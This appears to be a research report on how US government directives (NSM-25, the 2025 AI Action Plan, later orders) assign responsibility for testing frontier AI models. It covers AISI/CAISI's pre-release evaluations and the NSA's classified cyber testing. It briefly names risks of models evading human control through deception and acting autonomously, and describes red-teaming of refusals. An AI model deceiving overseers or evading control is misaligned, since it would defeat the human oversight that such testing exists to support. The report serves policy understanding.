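# Who is responsible for frontier AI risk in the US government: the 2024 national security memorandum and the 2025 AI Action Plan

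## The two documents and how far they bind agencies

No single US government agency is responsible for the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Presidents have divided the work among many departments and offices, largely by written directive. Two documents contain most of the assignments for the period between late 2024 and mid-2026. The first is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, which President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024. The second is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which President Donald Trump's administration published on July 23, 2025. NSM-25 gives agencies orders, many with deadlines, while the Action Plan makes recommendations. Both cover much more than risk, including worker training and the power supply for data centres, but each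 also contains the assignments that matter if a powerful model turns out to be dangerous. Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, but the Action Plan remains in place.

### Models, tests and testers

NSM-25 defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the best performance of its time, as judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contrasts such models with the AI of the decade before ChatGPT, when a system typically did one kind of job, such as recognising faces. Responsibility for general-purpose models is hard to assign because one model may be able to write an intrusion tool, answer questions about pathogens and discuss bomb materials, and different parts of the government handle those subjects.

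NSM-25 also uses the term "dual-use foundation model", which Biden had defined in an executive order a year earlier. It means a large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. This term and "frontier" can cover different models, because "frontier" depends on how a model ranks against others. A model drops out of the frontier category when better ones appear, though it may be no less dangerous than before.

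An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or will do. It may be a fixed set of questions that a computer scores, or red-teaming, in which experts play the adversary and try to draw out harmful behaviour. Testers may also modify the model first. The tests for nuclear risks in NSM-25 were to cover models as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples. Testing fine-tuned models matters because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, can fine-tune it too.

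Some of these tests have to be secret. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon requires questions about the hard parts of the problem and correct answers to them, and both may come from classified weapons data. Publishing the questions would show an adversary which steps the government thinks are hard. Biden therefore split the work between the Commerce Department, which would lead voluntary unclassified testing, and agencies with secret expertise, which would build their own classified tests.

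The main agencies are these:

- The Commerce Department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST in turn houses the government's AI testing centre, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile.
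- The Department of Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Defense Department runs the armed forces. Since September 2025 it has used "Department of War" as a second name, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.
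- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects sensitive government computers. Its director is the "National Manager" for national security systems, a role that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out in more detail.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the 18 organisations of the intelligence community.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the Defense Department.
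- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the president's science office.

Agencies had to submit most of their NSM-25 reports to the national security adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs.

### Where each document came from

Each document began as an assignment in a presidential executive order. Biden's was the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum on AI and national security. The deadline was July 26, 2024, and Biden signed the finished memorandum 90 days later.

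Section 4.8 of the 2023 order made a fairly narrow request, covering the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI and the threat from adversaries' use of it. NSM-25 covers both, but its section 3.3 goes further and deals with testing models that private companies build. The drafters presented that section as consistent with the order's broader safety taskings and as a clarification of which agency does what. It meant more than that for the Commerce Department's testing centre. A senior Biden administration official, whom CSIS quotes without a name, called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the centre, though any later president could withdraw it with a signature.

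*Executive Order 14179*, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, called for the Action Plan. Section 4 gave three officials 180 days to submit a plan for keeping and extending American dominance in AI. The plan came out on July 23, a day after the deadline, signed by the holders of those three offices: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, but he did not sign it. He ordered the plan but did not, in that document, order anyone to carry it out.

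### What "shall" and "recommended" are worth

Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, counts more than 80 compulsory assignments in NSM-25, marked by the word "shall". The Action Plan's stated objective is "to articulate policy recommendations", and it lists its assignments as bullet points under "Recommended Policy Actions". Hardly any have a date. One exception is a recommendation that CAISI host meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year. Some also lack a responsible agency. For example, one entry would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it does not specify which agency would impose the requirement. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary released by the same institute on the day the plan was published,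 welcomed the sections on testing and interpretability but added that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

The contrast in wording is real, but it is easy to make too much of it, because the two documents share three limits.

Neither document binds companies. As Shaw points out, the safety provisions of NSM-25 put no obligation on any private firm, and all the testing in it is voluntary. By contrast, in section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order, Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-teaming, among other things. His authority to do so came from the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to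 any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither NSM-25 nor the Action Plan uses a statute in this way to get models tested.

The two documents also do not create legal authority. Section 8 of NSM-25 preserves each department's existing legal powers and makes every task subject to applicable law. An agency that lacked the power to demand a model from a developer before the memorandum was issued in October 2024 did not gain that power from it.

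The third limit is money. Section 8 also makes the taskings "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning the money that Congress has voted. CSIS notes that the executive branch can do little to raise spending on data centres and power lines without new legislation, and the same is true of a classified testing laboratory. An agency with a new duty and no new budget has to take staff from other work. The same constraint applies to Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service observed in July 2026 that the order also relied on existing appropriations.

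The memorandum's remaining force comes from the president's authority over agency heads. A department head who ignores a presidential "shall" risks displeasing the president and perhaps losing the job. Outsiders cannot enforce the memorandum in court, because under section 8 it creates no enforceable right. Its force therefore depends on whether the current president wants the work done. Shaw noted in January 2025 that Trump could rescind the memorandum or informally tell agency heads to stop or change their work on parts of it. An official comparing the two documents in August 2025 would have had an order from a former president and advice from the current president's senior staff, and it is at least plausible that the advice carried more weight.

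### How to read a tasking

A tasking is a sentence in a presidential document that gives a named agency a job. What it commits anyone to depends on which agency it names, which verb it uses, when the work is due, who receives the result, and what happens if the agency does nothing. The table compares two sentences on the same subject on these five points, one from section 3.3(e)(i) of NSM-25 and one from the final part of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*.

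| Question | NSM-25 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce, acting through AISI | CAISI at Commerce leads; other agencies with weapons or cyber expertise collaborate |
| Verb | "Shall pursue" voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before release | "Evaluate" frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
| Deadline | 180 days (April 22, 2025) | None |
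| Recipient of the result | National security adviser, other agencies as appropriate, and the models' developers | None specified |
| Consequence of default | None stated | None stated |

"Pursue" is a weaker verb than "complete", and the sentence in NSM-25 is also subject to the cooperation of the private sector. If every company had refused, AISI could have met its duty by asking. The Action Plan's "evaluate" has no such condition, but it is a recommendation. Elsewhere in section 3.3 of NSM-25, two agencies with the same 120-day deadline have different duties. The NSA "shall develop" a capability to test models for cyberattack risk, while the Energy Department "shall seek to develop" one for nuclear and radiological risk. If both had tried and failed, only the NSA would have been in default.

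When a document assigns a task to a department "acting through" one of its units, the unit does the work but the department remains answerable for it. Agencies listed after "in coordination with" or "in consultation with" are helpers, and neither document defines how much say they have. Some tasks are shared by several agencies with no lead. NSM-25, for example, gave Energy, Homeland Security and AISI joint responsibility for a roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests of AI models, and it is hard to say which of them would be at fault if the roadmap were never produced.

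The memorandum's deadline of April 23, 2025 makes it possible, at least in principle, to tell whether AISI failed to pursue its tests. The Action Plan's recommendation has no deadline, so the fair question is whether anyone has acted on it at all.

How much outsiders can check an agency's compliance depends on who receives the work. Guidance to developers should result in a public document, but an agency can fully comply with an instruction to give feedback to the national security adviser without publishing anything. In that case, the lack of a public record is weak evidence that the agency neglected the task.

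The nearest thing to a sanction in NSM-25 is a reporting duty in section 6. The heads of seven bodies, including Commerce and Energy, had to give the president a detailed account of what they had done about each of their taskings, within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. Any missed duty should have shown up in these reports to the president, who alone had the power to act on it.

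### When the duties came due

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 covers managing AI risks and has more duties with deadlines than any other section. The deadlines are counted from October 24, 2024.

| Days | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | February 21, 2025 | NSA to develop classified tests for cyberattack risk; Energy to seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 180 | April 22, 2025 | AISI to pursue tests of two models, issue guidance to developers, and develop or recommend benchmarks; Energy to complete first nuclear evaluations; National Science Foundation to seek to convene researchers and publishers on risky biological and chemical models |
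| 210 | May 22, 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI to produce a roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests |
| 240 | June 21, 2025 | Several departments to support AI tools for biosafety and biosecurity |
| 270 | July 21, 2025 | AISI and Energy to send the president their first reports on test results; Energy to set up a pilot project for classified biological and chemical tests |
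| 540 | April 17, 2026 | OSTP and other White House offices to develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

The law firm Alston & Bird, in its own summary of the memorandum, reached the same date for the 180-day duties.

Trump took office on January 20, 2025, 88 days after Biden issued the memorandum. The earliest deadline in the table fell 32 days into Trump's term, so every dated duty to test models or report on the tests came due under him. Only two deadlines in the public text fell under Biden. They were for setting up a working group on buying AI, due on day 30, and a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers, due on day 45.

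Four months is a short time to build a secret testing capability from scratch. But Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before a presidential election, and his White House must have known that another administration might receive the results. Any work that agencies finished before Trump took office on January 20, 2025 was early, so whether they met their duties is almost entirely a question about his administration.

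Every deadline in the table passed while the memorandum was still in force, the last of them 49 days before Trump rescinded it. The yearly reports are a partial exception. AISI and the Energy Department each owed a first report in July 2025 and a second within a year, but the memorandum was no longer in force by July 2026.

### Was NSM-25 still in force?

On his first day back in office Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), a list of 78 revocations. Executive Order 14110 is on it. NSM-25, which exists because of that order, is not. Instead, section 3(c) told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and to recommend within 45 days, by March 6, 2025, which ones to rescind. (The order abbreviates the adviser's title to "NSA", which can mislead a reader looking for the agency.)

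Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump ordered a second review, this time of everything officials had done under the revoked order. That included NSM-25, which was issued to fulfil section 4.8 of the order, according to the memorandum's first sentence. The revocation also rescinded provisions that the memorandum relies on. Its definitions, including that of "dual-use foundation model", come from the 2023 order, and the guidance that AISI was to write had to build on guidelines the same order had called for.

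For the next year, NSM-25 is best described as formally still in place but under review. In the April 2025 Just Security podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, the host Brianna Rosen said the memorandum remained in place for now. Her guest Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, thought it was presumably among the documents under review, and said that observers of the national security side were in "wait and see mode". Both were outside government by then and relying on the public record, so their remarks are informed opinion and not an official statement of the memorandum's status.

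The 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, appears to have remained in force until Trump rescinded and replaced it, along with "associated guidance", in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum mainly concerns the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. A president has little reason to rescind a document that has already lapsed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 also suggests that NSM-25 had been having effects, since it said the older memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* likewise described NSM-25 as having governed AI in national security since 2024. NSPM-11 does not list the "associated guidance", so the text leaves unclear which agency policies were rescinded with NSM-25.

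A directive can remain formally in force while staff stop acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in January 2025 that when a new president repeals an executive order, career staff generally stop new work, wind down whatever the review finds objectionable, and resume normal operations only once the new administration has reaffirmed a programme. NSM-25 itself was not repealed before June 2026, but the order behind it was, and a cautious official might well have treated the two alike. Whether each duty in the table lapsed in practice therefore has to be judged separately, from what each agency produced.

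Counting from its signature, NSM-25 was in force for 88 days under Biden and 501 under Trump. It overlapped with the Action Plan from July 23, 2025 to June 5, 2026, and the two sometimes conflicted. NSM-25 reserved the assessment of nuclear risk for the Energy Department, while the Action Plan put CAISI in the lead for evaluating all national security risks, including nuclear ones, in collaboration with other agencies. Neither text establishes which should prevail.

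### The part nobody outside can read

NSM-25 has a classified annex that, according to section 1, addresses additional sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI" that threatens national security. The annex evidently also assigned tasks, because the yearly reports required by section 6 had to cover them too.

The public text establishes the duties it states, but agencies may have had others in the classified annex. The White House disclosed only one of the annex's subjects, adversaries' use of AI. That makes the annex less likely to have contained, for example, rules on testing American companies' models, but the word "including" leaves room for other subjects. The same uncertainty remains after the rescission. In section 3(d) of NSPM-11, Trump promised a classified annex of his own within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, so a 2024 duty that is missing from the public text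 of NSPM-11 may have moved to the new annex.

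## Testing models before release: the Commerce Department's role

Since 2024, the US government's main tester of commercial AI models has been a small centre at NIST, which began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and has since had two other names. The centre predates the 2024 national security memorandum (NSM-25). According to NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it grew out of the executive order Biden signed in 2023. The memorandum added a written list of duties, some with deadlines. The centre still tests models, but that list is no longer in force, and the public texts that replaced it contain fewer duties.

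### What NSM-25 told AISI to do

NSM-25 made Commerce, acting through AISI, the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release (section 3.3(c)). Without such a contact, a company with a new model might get separate requests from the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security, each with its own terms for handling the model, and could reasonably turn them all down. Because Commerce was the primary contact but not the only one allowed, other agencies could still approach developers themselves.

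Commerce also had to build a lasting capability to lead unclassified testing before release on behalf of the whole government. This testing was to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", the memorandum's term for the risk that a model acts harmfully without human direction. Where appropriate, it was also to cover risks to civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

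Biden excluded two subjects from AISI's responsibilities. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, and under section 3.3(d), AISI had no part in judging whether a model was fit for the government's own national security work. An intelligence agency that wanted to use a model for that work had to evaluate it itself. AISI might therefore test whether a model endangered the public while an intelligence agency tested whether the same model was reliable enough to use, and a good result on one test would be weak evidence about the other question.

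Section 3.3(e) contains the specific tasks. Within 180 days AISI had to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to cover four abilities:

- helping with offensive cyber operations
- speeding up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automating the development and deployment of other models that can do these things.

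The last item covers a model that is fairly harmless in itself but makes it much easier to build a dangerous one. AISI could add other risks to the list. The developer was among those who received the results, so it could fix a problem before release. If the developer chose not to, AISI had no power to delay the release.

AISI had the same 180-day deadline to issue guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models. The guidance had to explain how to measure abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyberattacks, how to prevent misuse, and how to test whether the preventive measures work. It also had to cover risk management from before development through to release, and societal risks such as people using models to harass or impersonate others. Separately, AISI had to develop or recommend benchmarks for general ability in science, mathematics, coding and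 reasoning.

Other agencies' duties depended on AISI's guidance. CISA was to help apply it to critical infrastructure. Agencies that built and released their own models trained on biological or chemical data had to follow AISI's safety guidance on those subjects, but only once AISI had published it.

Under Section 3.3(e)(iv), if AISI or any other agency determined that someone could use a dual-use foundation model to harm public safety significantly, AISI was to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending what to do. For example, if the NSA found in a classified test that an unreleased model could break into a widely used type of server, it would take the finding to AISI, AISI would pass it to the company, and the company would decide how to respond. The section set no deadline for the warning.

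Under section 3.3(f)(i), all agencies that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems also had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing. Within 270 days, and at least yearly after that, AISI had to report to the president on the tests it had run or received, whether the models had needed mitigations, whether these had worked, and how good the testing methods were. In principle, this made AISI the one office that could see everything the government knew about dangerous models, but the sharing rule was subject to the usual protections for classified information, and the most worrying results were likely to be classified.

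### The 2024 agreements and published tests

AISI could test an unreleased model only if the developer provided it. On August 29, 2024, eight weeks before Biden issued NSM-25, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for AISI to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also do joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks, and AISI planned to work closely with the UK's AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so AISI's access depended on the companies remaining willing to provide it.

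The institutes' first published test under this arrangement was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. Anthropic confirmed the test in an addendum to the model's documentation and added that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had independently assessed the model. US AISI and UK AISI published their findings on November 19 in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

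MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the institutes ran separate but complementary tests, so "joint" slightly overstates how closely they worked together. The tests covered biology, cyber, software and safeguards, and for biology only the US results appeared. One advantage of this approach is that two teams examining the same model with different methods are less likely to miss the same problems.

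The safeguards tests checked whether the model would refuse requests it was supposed to refuse. The American testers marked its answers with an automated grader, which was a second language model. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the grader's instructions and describes how the testers developed it. Automated grading lets a small team check far more answers than people could read, but the team has to trust that the grader is accurate.

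The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that the results revealed significant shortcomings on both biology and safeguards. It pointed to tests in which the model, given software for analysing biological data, did as well as human experts on some tasks. The group wanted stronger federal oversight, so it had reason to stress the alarming parts. Still, the two findings together matter more than either alone, because a model that is good at biology is more dangerous if users can get past its refusals.

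The other published report covers o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. In it, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) assessed the model's abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. For software and AI development, the British institute used agent-based tests, in which a model works through a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. Such tests come closer to measuring whether a model could help build other models, one of the abilities on the memorandum's list.

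These two reports may not both count toward AISI's duty to pursue tests of two models. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so on a strict reading only the o1 test counts. A more generous reading would count both, since the duty plainly described work that AISI had already begun. Even the strict reading would not prove that AISI failed in its duty, because it only had to "pursue" the tests and did not have to publish them. Neither report has a separate domain for chemical weapons or autonomous malicious behaviour, although the memorandum required testing for both.

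### The new name and the new list

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The 180-day deadlines had passed six weeks earlier, and the first yearly report to the president was due in seven weeks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties for the renamed center. The table compares them with the duties in NSM-25.

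| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | Lutnick's list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with companies | Government's primary contact for voluntary testing | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research |
| Testing | Lead voluntary unclassified tests before release | Lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements; timing not stated |
| Security risks | Cyber, biological, chemical, system autonomy, others as appropriate | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical |
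| Civil rights and liberties | Test for these where appropriate | Absent |
| Minimum number of models | Two within 180 days | None |
| Guidance | Testing, misuse, societal risks and risk management | Measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help with voluntary standards |
| Test methods | Develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities | Develop evaluation methods with other agencies |
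| Warning a developer of danger | AISI is the main channel | Absent |
| Report to the president | Yearly | Absent |
| Other agencies' results | Due within 30 days | General coordination, no deadline |
| Foreign AI systems | Absent | Assess their abilities, adoption, security flaws and possible backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | Absent | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" rules abroad |

Lutnick kept the centre's core testing duties almost word for word. It remained the companies' main contact and continued to lead unclassified evaluations, including those for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

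Some of the omissions may mean little, because a press statement is a summary. The duty to warn a developer about a dangerous model could easily continue as ordinary practice without being mentioned. "Demonstrable" is harder to interpret because Lutnick did not define it. It could mean that the centre should work on risks it can measure, which any testing body would want to do. It could also exclude dangers that nobody has yet clearly shown in a real model. System autonomy, the one named security risk missing from his list, was the most likely to fit that description in 2025. But "such as" leaves the list open, so the statement did not rule out work on autonomy.

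The omission of civil rights and liberties from the new list looks deliberate. In the same statement, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd criticism of AISI, which had no power to regulate anyone and tested models only with the developers' agreement. But it does explain why the list left out work on discrimination or impersonation.

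NSM-25 was still formally in force when Lutnick spoke. A department head cannot repeal a president's memorandum, so the duties he left out, including the yearly report to the president, remained Commerce's responsibility for another year.

### The centre in the Action Plan

Seven weeks after the renaming, the White House's Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, working with their developers and with agencies expert in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Lutnick had named a narrower range of risks, without mentioning nuclear weapons. The plan justified the evaluations on the grounds that American models lead the world, so dangers in them are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. This reasoning gives the government cause to test American models even if it trusts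 the companies that make them.

The plan's other recommendations for the centre include building and updating national security evaluations, recruiting leading AI researchers, and publishing guidelines that federal agencies can use to test AI systems for their own purposes. The guidance in NSM-25, by contrast, was for the companies building the models. The plan also puts CAISI in charge of assessing adversaries' AI systems. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock counted the emphasis on standard-setting by CAISI among the plan's strengths.

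Neither the Action Plan's entry on these evaluations nor Lutnick's list mentions testing "before release". CAISI could have followed both to the letter by testing models already on sale. That would have defeated much of the purpose, because a developer can withhold or repair a model before release, but nobody can recall it once its weights are on thousands of computers. Whether testing before release continued through 2025 therefore depends on what the centre arranged with the companies.

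### Testing under the new name

Pre-release testing continued and expanded. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before public release, later assessments and other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. Including Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, NIST has named five companies, and Meta is not among them.

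The 2026 announcement describes the testing in more detail than the 2024 one. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because a refusal may hide an ability that a determined user could still reach. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which NSM-25 had left to other agencies. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

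By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is a large number compared with the two reports of 2024, though it may include tests done after release. It shows that the centre was busy and that companies were handing over their newest models. NIST did not name the models or give findings, and the total does not show whether any developer changed a model as a result of the tests.

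NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements," which is consistent with developers making changes. The statement also suggests that companies still receive warnings about dangerous abilities during routine testing, whether or not any document requires it.

Outsiders could then see much less of the centre's work. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular systems had suddenly ceased. Some work connected with the centre still appears. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as the first from Scale's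 partnership with the centre. But a benchmark is a set of test questions and a way of scoring the answers, so publishing one does not tell the public how the government thinks any particular model performed.

The centre has little money and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST named as director in the May announcement, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, and other staff have left. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

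### Did the work change with the name?

Commentators disagreed about the renaming from the start. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece a month later, saw a shift in national priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Both were judging an announcement, but the renamed body now has a record of more than a year to assess.

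On testing, later events fit MacKenzie's reading better. The centre stayed inside NIST, kept working with the companies that had signed agreements in 2024, and added three more. It also kept testing models before release, though its published instructions no longer required this. By 2026 it was working with more companies and running more tests, whereas one would expect fewer of both if the renaming had been the start of a quiet closure.

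Carvao's account fits the rest of the record. The new instructions omit civil rights, societal harms and system autonomy, and in the Action Plan the White House also told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework for managing AI risks. Over the same period the centre gained work on foreign models and access to classified testing, so its scope shifted towards national security rather than simply narrowing. That may be an improvement for someone worried mainly about weapons and cyberattacks, but people worried about discrimination, or about a model that acts against its operators' wishes, have less reason to welcome it.

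The centre has never had much political independence. It has always belonged to a department whose head the president can dismiss, and Biden ordered it to report to the White House. But in 2024 it published accounts of its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so outsiders could judge the methods for themselves. Critics told ABC News that officials might now alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, and this fear grew when staff began reporting informally to the White House. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

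There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but because the findings are unpublished, there would be none even if someone had. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" and should ask for evidence that others can verify. The same standard seems fair for the government's tests. On the present record, the centre is probably doing more testing than it did in 2024, and the public is less able to judge whether the testing is any good.

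### Which text now carries the mandate?

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, ending every duty in section 3.3. He addressed its replacement, NSPM-11, to 15 officials but not to the Secretary of Commerce, who was an addressee of the 2024 memorandum. In the new memorandum, the White House mentions neither CAISI nor the testing of commercial models on the public's behalf. The closest provision requires the NSA's director, acting for the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI for national security. Writing those methods is separate from checking whether a company's next product could help someone make a weapon.

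Three days earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which does concern commercial models before release. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by the NSA. The order mentions Commerce only as a department they must consult, through the director of NIST, and does not name CAISI. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

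The centre's mandate therefore rests on the Secretary of Commerce's directives and the Action Plan. NIST named these two sources in May 2026 when it explained why CAISI had renegotiated its agreements. It did not mention NSM-25, which was still in force. The department had evidently stopped treating the memorandum as the basis for this work, at least in public, before Trump rescinded it.

The centre's role rests on the Secretary's directives, which he can rewrite without asking Congress or issuing a regulation, and on the Action Plan, which is advice. Its agreements with developers give it access that no presidential document guarantees, but these also depend on consent. No public text in force still requires other agencies to send the centre their test results within 30 days, or requires the centre to report to the president each year. The centre also no longer has a formal duty to warn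 a developer that its model could seriously harm the public, although it may still do so.

The centre may have duties that have not been made public. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not describe that role. In September, Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News noted that his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, so it is unclear whether the centre has any part in that either.

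On September 29 Trump ordered departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by October CAISI had its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

A statute would give the centre a firmer basis than any of these texts, because a new president or Secretary could not withdraw it alone. In January 2026 a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on the Action Plan, with Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as the only listed witness. The committee's charter for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), states that the hearing would inform future legislation, including a bill to renew the National AI Initiative Act.

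## Testing for cyberattack ability: from shared testing to an NSA threshold

Biden gave the NSA the classified part of the government's testing of AI models for cyberattack ability. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, went further by putting the agency's director in charge of a classified threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the government invites its developer to share it before release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, long before the threshold was due, the Commerce Department's use of a separate power took two of Anthropic's models offline.

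### The 2024 division of labour

The White House assigned unclassified cyber tests to AISI and classified ones to the NSA's AI Security Center. Section 3.3(f)(ii) of NSM-25 gave the center 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The tests had to assess how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

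Measuring how much a model helps an attacker is harder than measuring whether it can hack. A model that solves a set of practice exercises may add little to what a trained intelligence service can already do, yet save a less skilled criminal weeks of work. Testers therefore need some idea of how long an attack takes without the model, and the NSA is better placed than NIST to know. The NSA could also try a model on secret software flaws, which an unclassified test cannot use. But it can tell the developer less than NIST can about the results.

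Outsiders had no good way to check whether the NSA met its deadline. Section 3.3 did not require the agency to announce that the tests existed. It called for yearly summaries of results from AISI and the Energy Department, but not from the NSA. It also called for the AI Security Center to publish unclassified guidance where appropriate, but that guidance was to cover weaknesses in AI systems, not their ability to attack other computers.

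The Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI to lead on cyber risks, among others, with help from expert agencies. The NSA is an obvious candidate to help, but the recommendation set it no deadline and did not mention classified tests. The two documents were compatible on this point, since CAISI could lead the overall effort while the NSA ran the classified tests. The plan also warned that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", a line that LawAI quoted approvingly.

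### From Mythos to a signed order

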